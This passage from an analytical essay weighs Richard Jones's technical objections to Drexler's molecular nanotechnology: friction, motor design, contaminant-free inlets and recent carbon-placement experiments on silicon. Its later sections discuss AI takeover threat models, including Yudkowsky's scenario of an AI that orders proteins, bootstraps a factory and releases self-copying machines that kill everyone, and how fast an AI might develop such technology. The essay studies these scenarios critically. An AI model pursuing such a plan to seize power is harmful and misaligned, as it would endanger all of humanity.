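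A cubic centimetre of machinery with a sliding surface every 10 nanometres has 100 square metres of sliding surface. With Freitas's value of *k*, friction produces 4 watts of heat when the surfaces move at a centimetre a second, 40 kilowatts at a metre a second and 4 megawatts at 10 metres a second. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, quotes Drexler's claim that one could cool a cubic centimetre producing about 100 kilowatts. On these assumptions, the machinery reaches 100 kilowatts at about 1.6 metres a second.

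Slowing down helps much less when atoms stick and snap. The friction force then hardly depends on speed, so halving the speed only halves the rate of heating, and the heat per product stays the same. If all the surfaces in that cubic centimetre had as much friction as Harrison's did at 3 gigapascals, they would give off 450 megawatts at a centimetre a second, and would have to slow to about 2 micrometres a second to stay within Drexler's cooling limit. Designers would have to avoid this kind of contact nearly everywhere, because no practical slowdown would make up for it.

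Vassar, in his reply under Jones's post, thought that friction might force a slowdown by a factor of two or three, which could spread "the first year of radical transformation over two years". A threefold slowdown cuts drag heating ninefold. That would compensate for a modest mistake in Drexler's figures, but not for the much larger gap between them and Harrison's. Wang suggested running the machines slower and colder. Cooling can increase friction where surfaces match, because the hydrogen atoms need thermal motion to swing out of each other's way. In Harrison's head-on case at 3 gigapascals, the friction coefficient rose from 0.15 at room temperature to 0.25 at 70 K.

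The square rule also fails at very high speeds. Simulations presented to the American Physical Society (2006) showed friction between nanotubes changing in complicated ways once the tubes slid about as fast as their atoms vibrate. According to Freitas, the simulated planetary gear that Phoenix and Jones argued about ran stably when its surfaces moved at less than 10 metres a second, but not when it turned at around 100 billion revolutions a second. This is good evidence that excessive speed, rather than the design, caused the failure.

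### The electrostatic motor

In the version of Drexler's motor that Freitas describes, a disc 390 nanometres across and 25 nanometres thick turns between two hollow electrodes. The rim picks up electric charge inside one electrode and carries it across a gap of about 3 nanometres into the other, where it swaps the charge for one of the opposite sign. A voltage between the electrodes pulls the charges across, which turns the disc. A Van de Graaff generator works in reverse, using a moving belt to carry charge and build up a voltage.

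At 10 volts the motor would draw about 110 nanoamperes and deliver 1.1 microwatts. It would turn some 800 million times a second, with its rim moving at around 1,000 metres a second. The power density would be about 4 × 10¹⁴ watts per cubic metre, billions of times that of the micromachined motors of the 1990s. Drexler estimated the efficiency at over 99 per cent, which means that all losses, including friction, must total less than about 1 per cent. With Freitas's value of *k*, a bearing 25 nanometres long would waste about 0.15 per cent of the output around a shaft 20 nanometres thick, but 1.2 per cent around a shaft 40 nanometres thick, which exceeds that limit.

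Jones called the design very ingenious, but thought that more and more difficulties emerged in the details. The rim gains its charge by making electrical contact with materials that have different work functions (the work function is the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material). Drexler had not chosen the materials. Metals are the obvious candidates, and their surfaces are prone to rearranging. Two metal surfaces would also stick if they touched, so the electrons have to cross a small gap by quantum tunnelling. The tunnelling current falls off exponentially as the gap widens:

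current ∝ exp(−2*d*√(2*mφ*)/*ħ*)

where *d* is the width of the gap, *m* the mass of the electron, *φ* the work function and *ħ* the reduced Planck constant. For a work function of 4 eV, a shift of 0.02 nanometres, the typical thermal movement of a part with a stiffness of 10 N/m, changes the current about 1.5-fold. A shift of 0.1 nanometres changes it nearly eightfold.

Jones concluded that the motor needs "exquisite precision", but that depends on how long the rim has to charge. If a stretch of rim charges like a capacitor and normally reaches 99.3 per cent of full charge before it leaves the electrode, it would still reach 96.4 per cent with the gap widened by 0.02 nanometres. Thermal motion of that size would make the motor slightly noisy without stopping it. A permanent error is more serious, because a gap built 0.1 nanometres too wide would leave the rim with less than half its charge.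 A gap built too narrow might let the surfaces touch and stick.

In 2008 Petr Král and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago simulated a motor driven by tunnelling, in which a nanotube shaft with conducting blades turned by 60 or 120 degrees for each electron that tunnelled through. Physics World's *Tunnelling electrons could drive nanomotors* reports that the team expected it to work at room temperature and to tolerate single-atom defects. The simulation makes Jones's worry about tunnelling less pressing, but it does not supply the missing materials for Drexler's motor. Rintamaki wrote in 2024 that no motor made by mechanosynthesis existed.

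Several people replied that MNT could use a different drive. Vassar suggested diamond or nanotube pistons that would carry force in from outside, though another reader asked what would push the pistons. Wang proposed lasers as a stopgap. Drexler had also designed a simpler electrical drive, in which one plate of a capacitor moves by a nanometre and pushes with up to a billionth of a newton. Larger motors already run on similar principles. According to the American Physical Society's *Tiny Machines*, the Berkeley physicist Alex Zettl built one in 2003 that was 500 nanometres across, with a gold plate for a rotor and nested nanotubes for bearings.

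These alternatives are a good answer to the objection that MNT has no power source, but they do not support the claims about power density. The power density figure is for the disc motor, and nobody offered a comparable figure for pistons or lasers.

### Getting molecules in

An animation from the U.S. Naval Academy, where Harrison worked, shows why the interior has to be clean. A molecule of ethane, a simple hydrocarbon, is caught between two sliding diamond surfaces. The sliding tears a hydrogen atom off it. The loose atom then pulls a hydrogen atom out of the lower surface, and the rest of the ethane bonds to the bare spot. This leaves a lump on the surface, and Harrison's other simulations, which included methyl groups, showed that a small lump can greatly increase friction. Oxygen, which reacts readily with bare carbon, could do more harm.

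Jones said that MNT would need an extreme ultra-high vacuum, but pressure is an awkward measure for such small chambers. One loose molecule in a cubic micrometre amounts to about 0.004 pascals, tens of thousands of times too high for an ultra-high vacuum, so a chamber that size meets the standard only when it is empty.

Jones wrote that anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment knows that the trouble comes at the feed-throughs, where something has to pass between the inside and the outside. He described Drexler's inlet as a "molecular mill", of which *Nanosystems* gives only a rough sketch. Freitas, however, describes a mill as a system of belts and rollers that handles molecules already inside. The sorting rotors that Forrest described at Nottingham let the molecules in, so Jones's criticism applies to the rotors. The main evidence that the rotors could work is that cells have pumps in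 their membranes, but those pumps are flexible and still work if they make occasional mistakes, such as when a calcium pump lets the wrong ion through.

The "100% efficiency" that Jones demanded of the pump is impossible if taken literally, as he himself told a reader who had suggested filters and osmosis. Moving a molecule from a place where its kind is scarce to one where it is *R* times as concentrated takes at least *kT* ln *R* of energy, which becomes infinite for perfect purity. But the minimum is still small for very high purity. Cutting a contaminant by a factor of 10¹⁵ at 300 K takes at least 0.9 eV per molecule removed, about a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, and each further factor of ten adds only 0.06 eV.

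The pump also has to distinguish between molecules. A rigid pocket can exclude molecules too big to fit, but water and oxygen are small, so a pocket made for something larger will often have room for them. The pocket then has to bind the right molecule more tightly. In the simplest case, a single pocket that favoured the right molecule by 10¹⁵ to 1 would have to bind it 0.9 eV more strongly. Drexler proposed putting several rotors in a row, each purifying what the last one let through. Freitas assumed a factor of about 10⁴ per stage, which needs a difference of only 0.24 eV. The factors multiply only if the stages fail independently, and a leak around the edge of the wheels would bypass them all.

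Freitas thought that a purity of one stray molecule in 10¹⁰ would be enough for a medical device a micrometre across, because the device could hold only about 10¹⁰ small molecules. That is reasonable for a tank filled once, but a factory keeps taking in more molecules. The table below uses Drexler's figure of a million molecules a second for one mill and his design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, for a factory that makes about a kilogram an hour. It assumes that the factory runs on acetylene.

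| Strays among the molecules admitted | One mill | Whole factory |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 in a million | about 3 a second | 8 × 10¹⁹ an hour |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | one every 2.8 hours | 2 × 10¹⁵ an hour |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | one every 32 years | 2 × 10¹⁰ an hour |

The first row is the industrial "six sigma" standard, which one reader had suggested as a more realistic target than Jones's. Contamination at that level would ruin a mill almost at once. At Freitas's level of purity, nearly a third of the mills would take in a contaminant within an hour. At Drexler's level, about 3 per cent would do so in a year. A factory could probably survive that if it could detect damaged mills and work around them. Jones asked for more purity than a factory needs, but the real requirement is still extremely strict, and a rough sketch of a rotor does not show that a rigid pump could meet it.

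The outside of the inlet may get dirty too. In 2004 Jones warned that proteins in body fluids stick to most surfaces and would gum up the valves and filters. Hal replied that Freitas had considered non-stick coatings and mechanical scrapers for his artificial red blood cell design. In their 2008 letter Freitas and Merkle said that engineers could already control how strongly proteins stick to nanoparticles, and that sealed housings would protect the gears. A housing cannot protect the inlet this way, because the inlet must be open to the fluid.

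Vassar wrote that it was "very easy to see how interfaces could work", but did not describe one. Wang proposed thousands of parallel channels, so that the system could bypass a fouled one and replace it. Spare channels would help with blockages, but they would make leaks more likely if all of them opened into the same clean space. A designer would have to divide the interior into many small sealed compartments, so that a leaking channel contaminated only its own compartment.

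## Building the machines, and whether an AI could do it quickly

Jones's sixth challenge was to explain how anyone would build the first machine that could easily make molecular gears and motors, since that machine would itself consist of such parts. The problem also matters in arguments about AI, because some people expect an advanced AI to solve it within a few years and use the result against humanity.

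### Two routes to the first machine

MNT's supporters had two plans. Freitas and Merkle wanted to start with a scanning probe microscope, use it to place molecules on diamond one at a time, and improve the method until it could make machine parts. Drexler wanted to start with soft machines like those in cells and use them to build successively stiffer ones. Jones thought the microscope work would be formidably difficult but interesting science in its own right. He wrote of Drexler's plan, "I simply don't see how it could happen." Going from wet, flexible machines to dry, rigid ones would mean changing both the environment and the design method partway through.

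In 2014 Jones discussed this with a project investigating the risks of nanotechnology. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014*, he still found it completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, but he accepted that no specific technical argument ruled it out.

Drexler gave his answer to the same project four months later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). He described a gradual change instead of a jump. The first machine would work in water, rather like a 3D printer, with a head that moved in steps of about a nanometre. The head would strip protective chemical groups from chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the water would stick there without the head picking anything up. Later machines would hold each block in position but let random motion turn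 it the right way round. Engineers would then use less and less solvent as they learned to do without it. Drexler had not written much about that last stage.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about design, because a machine can evidently mix the two styles, but it is weaker on the environment. Building diamond requires positioning small molecules accurately, and Drexler accepted that thermal motion would stop the printer from doing so. It also requires tools with bare, highly reactive ends, which would react with much of what they touched in water. At some point a wet machine has to make a working dry one, and Drexler offered no design for that step.

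### The list of challenges, and ten months with diamond

Freitas and Merkle adopted much of Jones's criticism as their own research agenda. They had been collecting unsolved problems since 2001 and published them as the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. They wrote that the list incorporated the concerns of both Moriarty and Jones. Two entries repeat Jones's first challenge almost word for word. According to another entry, an exposed reactive site on a tool in a typical ultra-high vacuum has about 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule may spoil it.

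Jones had asked MNT's supporters to work with experts in scanning probe microscopes, and they recruited Moriarty. In 2008 his group at Nottingham set out to try mechanosynthesis on diamond. After ten months it had only a few poor images. A microscope tip loses its atomic shape in use. On silicon, an operator can restore it by applying a voltage pulse or pressing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the operator has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. A clean, flat surface is also much harder to prepare on diamond than on silicon. The group switched to silicon and had more success. Simulations of carbon pairs landing on diamond could not have revealed the problem with the tip, because they began with a perfect tool in place.

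The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to be assembling structures in parallel by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030. It published little after the early 2010s, but the work continued privately. According to a company scientist's biography in the conference announcement *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a firm called Nanofactory Corporation was pursuing it by 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle have co-written recent papers from the company.

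### Carbon on silicon

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat sample, and the operator seldom knows how the atoms at the tip are arranged. CBN Nano's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes molecules that sit on a silicon surface and, once activated, hold out a tiny carbon group. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), the company replaced the microscope's tip with a flat silicon chip and placed such molecules on the sample below. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure that can both image the chip and react with it. The team used this method to pull off hydrogen atoms repeatedly.

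The arrangement also avoids Moriarty's objection to growing a diamond handle around each tool. The molecule stands on its own three legs, so nobody has to grow a handle.

Cowie and colleagues used a molecule of this kind to place carbon. It has a small cage topped by a germanium atom, which holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. A voltage knocks off the iodine. The operator lines up the bare pair with a spot on the chip that has lost two hydrogen atoms, switches off the voltage, and brings the surfaces together. Each attempt goes 0.05 nanometres deeper until a bond forms. When the surfaces separate, the bond to germanium breaks and the pair stays on the chip.

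This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. Placing a second pair beside the first worked in 71 of 73. The team then added a pair to one already on the chip, making a chain of four carbons, in 45 of 49 attempts, and did the same to its neighbour in 27 of 32. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the eight-carbon pattern without a mistake. These rates are far better than the 20 per cent per placement in Freitas and Merkle's early simulations, but still far below what manufacturing would need. At 93 per cent, the chance of a hundred correct placements in a row is about one in a thousand. A part made from 1,000 pairs would need an error rate below 0.07 per cent to come out right half the time, unless the machine could correct its mistakes.

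The surface matters as much as the tool. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same molecule on bare silicon. It left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool to do nothing but remove silicon, mainly by replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 K. It could also pick up a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step, which is a simple form of error correction.

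Blue and colleagues also saw atoms rearrange themselves, the problem behind Jones's first challenge. After they removed one silicon atom from each of two neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind formed a new pair across the gap. By contrast, the carbon pairs that Cowie's team placed on hydrogen-covered silicon stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K. Both results fit the earlier calculations for diamond, in which a covering of hydrogen usually prevented rearrangement.

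The Nanofactory Collaboration's list includes seven laboratory milestones, preferably to be met on diamond. The table compares them with the company's published results.

| Milestone, using mechanical force alone | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Done on silicon |
| Add a hydrogen atom | Not among the reported results |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Done on silicon |
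| Carry out two or more steps at or near one site | Done on silicon |
| Build a new structure on diamond by a repeatable sequence | Not reported |
| Build a substantial three-dimensional diamond-like structure | Not reported |
| Build one with a strained shell | Not reported |

These experiments are progress on the microscope route and the sort of work Jones had asked for. They are also very slow and are done at very low temperatures. The four steps that Cowie's team counted took 351 attempts in all. One of Drexler's mills, at a million operations a second, would perform that many operations in about a third of a millisecond. Nobody has yet published a convincing plan for scaling up from one microscope to a factory.

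### "Diamondoid bacteria"

The best-known AI scenario takes Drexler's route instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Vassar later ran, imagines an AI that designs proteins, orders them from a commercial laboratory and gets someone to combine them. The proteins form a crude factory, which builds harder machines. The end product is what he called "diamondoid bacteria", which live on sunlight and the elements in air, copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He presented this as a lower bound, arguing that a mind much cleverer than ours would find something at least as effective. But the scenario as written depends on getting from soft machines to hard ones, and Jones could not see how to do that.

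In 2023 a computational physicist wrote a detailed sceptical reply that drew on Moriarty's experience rather than Jones's post, but reached several of the same conclusions. One problem the physicist raised was that in simulations by Freitas, Merkle and others, two carbon-placing tools fused if they met end to end, and a tool tore off hydrogen if it brushed against its neighbour. A factory would have to keep billions of these tools apart. The physicist guessed that MNT was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all, and called work on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead". Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off, and pointed out that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

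The "fairly dead" verdict now looks wrong, since CBN Nano was working throughout and placed its carbon pairs within three years. The physicist was right to suggest that silicon might have been a more useful material to study. The 60-year guess is harder to judge, because the company has taken only the first few steps, on an easier surface, and nobody knows how many remain.

One reader objected that what mattered was how much a million superintelligent AIs could do in a few years, not how fast humans do research. The reader guessed there was about an even chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamond. The physicist put the chance that diamond machinery could ever build copies of itself and everything else at no more than 10 per cent, so the two disagreed much more about AI than about diamond.

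Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond lattices mechanically. The physicist answered that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds too. Without diamond, much of Jones's critique no longer applies to the scenario, but the scenario also loses the support of *Nanosystems*, whose calculations are for stiff, diamond-like parts.

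### Thinking faster and experimenting faster

That people find a problem hard does not show that a much more capable AI would. Whether it would depends partly on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose the physicist's 60 years is right for humans, that a share *f* of that time goes on laboratory work an AI cannot hurry, and that the AI does everything else *s* times faster. The project then takes

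60 × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) years

If *s* is 1,000, the work would take 30 years if half the time is laboratory work, 6 years if a tenth is, and about 8 months if a hundredth is. Nobody has measured this fraction, *f*. A clever AI would also reduce it by choosing better experiments and running many at once, although that does not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

The recent experiments give some evidence both for and against the idea that calculation can replace experiment. When the microscope pulls a tool away, either the germanium-carbon bond or the silicon-carbon bond can break. Cowie's team calculated that the bonds' strengths differed by only about 0.06 eV, too little to predict confidently which would break. In the experiments, the germanium bond nearly always broke on hydrogen-covered silicon. More accurate calculations might have predicted this, but with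 the methods they had, the researchers needed the microscope to find out. Blue's team, however, reasoned in advance that swapping germanium for carbon would make a better tool for removing silicon, and it worked every time.

The physicist had assumed there would be no intelligence explosion in the next decade or so, and in 2023 he used AI mainly to help write code and funding applications. That account is out of date. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), researchers who study AI progress call it quite plausible that AIs would soon far surpass human experts once they had automated AI research. If that is right, *s* could be large, but it is much weaker evidence about *f*, since Moriarty's group spent its ten months on worn tips and difficult surfaces.

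The physicist also thought that an AI working in secret would either have to move at the pace of people in laboratories or first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build. The reader replied that AIs with a country's cooperation might build one in a year or two. This is plausible, but it differs from Yudkowsky's scenario, in which hardly anyone knows what is happening.

Vassar's remark that the first year of transformation might take two years was about noise and friction in machines that somebody had already built, so it does not answer the sixth challenge. His only comment on whether anybody would build them was that MNT looked no harder than some military technologies that everyone involved regarded as a matter of "when", not "if".

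Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. At that rate, one factory would become a million in under six hours. Jones doubted that such factories would turn out weapons quickly and cheaply, because prices would have to cover development costs, as they do for transistors. His point is sensible for a market, but an AI trying to seize power would not need to recover its costs. If Drexler is even roughly right about copying, nearly all the delay would come before the first factory existed.

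Very few people have tried to estimate that delay. Epoch AI, a research group, complains that forecasters have hardly considered how difficult particular technologies are, though they have thought hard about how capable AI will become. It suggests defining a technology precisely, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. It knew of only one public attempt, which concerned solar power. Jones's list would be a good starting point for another, since each entry describes work that somebody would have to do.

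### Drexler's complaint, and the biological alternative

Drexler now argues that the public debate has mostly been about the wrong idea. In the essay *When Ideas Round to False*, he says that a true but complicated claim loses its conditions as it spreads. Critics then refute the simplified version, and people reject the original too. His example is molecular manufacturing, which the popular press turned into tiny robots with fingers that stack atoms like toy bricks. He blames the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley in particular for attacking a proposal nobody had made.

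The complaint is fair to that extent, but it does not answer Jones, who was criticising the motor, inlet and bearings in *Nanosystems* itself. Drexler's essay does not mention him. The complaint applies better to Yudkowsky's scenario. The essay dismisses "a mythos of swarming nanobots", and in 2015 Drexler said that self-copying, organism-like devices had nothing to do with the factory machinery he proposed. He did accept that somebody could deliberately use a factory to make dangerous products.

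He is also more hopeful than he used to be about the part of his route that relies on soft materials such as proteins. His newsletter *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* credits deep learning with breakthroughs in protein engineering that open a path to molecular machinery. But he told readers they could ignore this prospect for most practical purposes, because more ordinary AI advances would change the world enough.

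Jones's objections concern the diamond stage, so they give little reassurance about an AI that stayed with biology. In 2014 he said that with £100 million for research, he would consider how to produce something like artificial bacteria. He admitted that these would in some ways resemble "grey goo", the runaway self-copying machines of popular fears. He was not especially worried about weapons made by MNT, because he found many existing weapons more frightening.

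People concerned about AI made a similar point when they discussed Jones's 2008 article, in which he wrote that machines confined to a cold vacuum would have almost no economic importance. One reader replied that a cold factory could still make dangerous things that worked in warm conditions. Another thought the argument hardly mattered, since a hostile AI would threaten humanity with or without nanotechnology.
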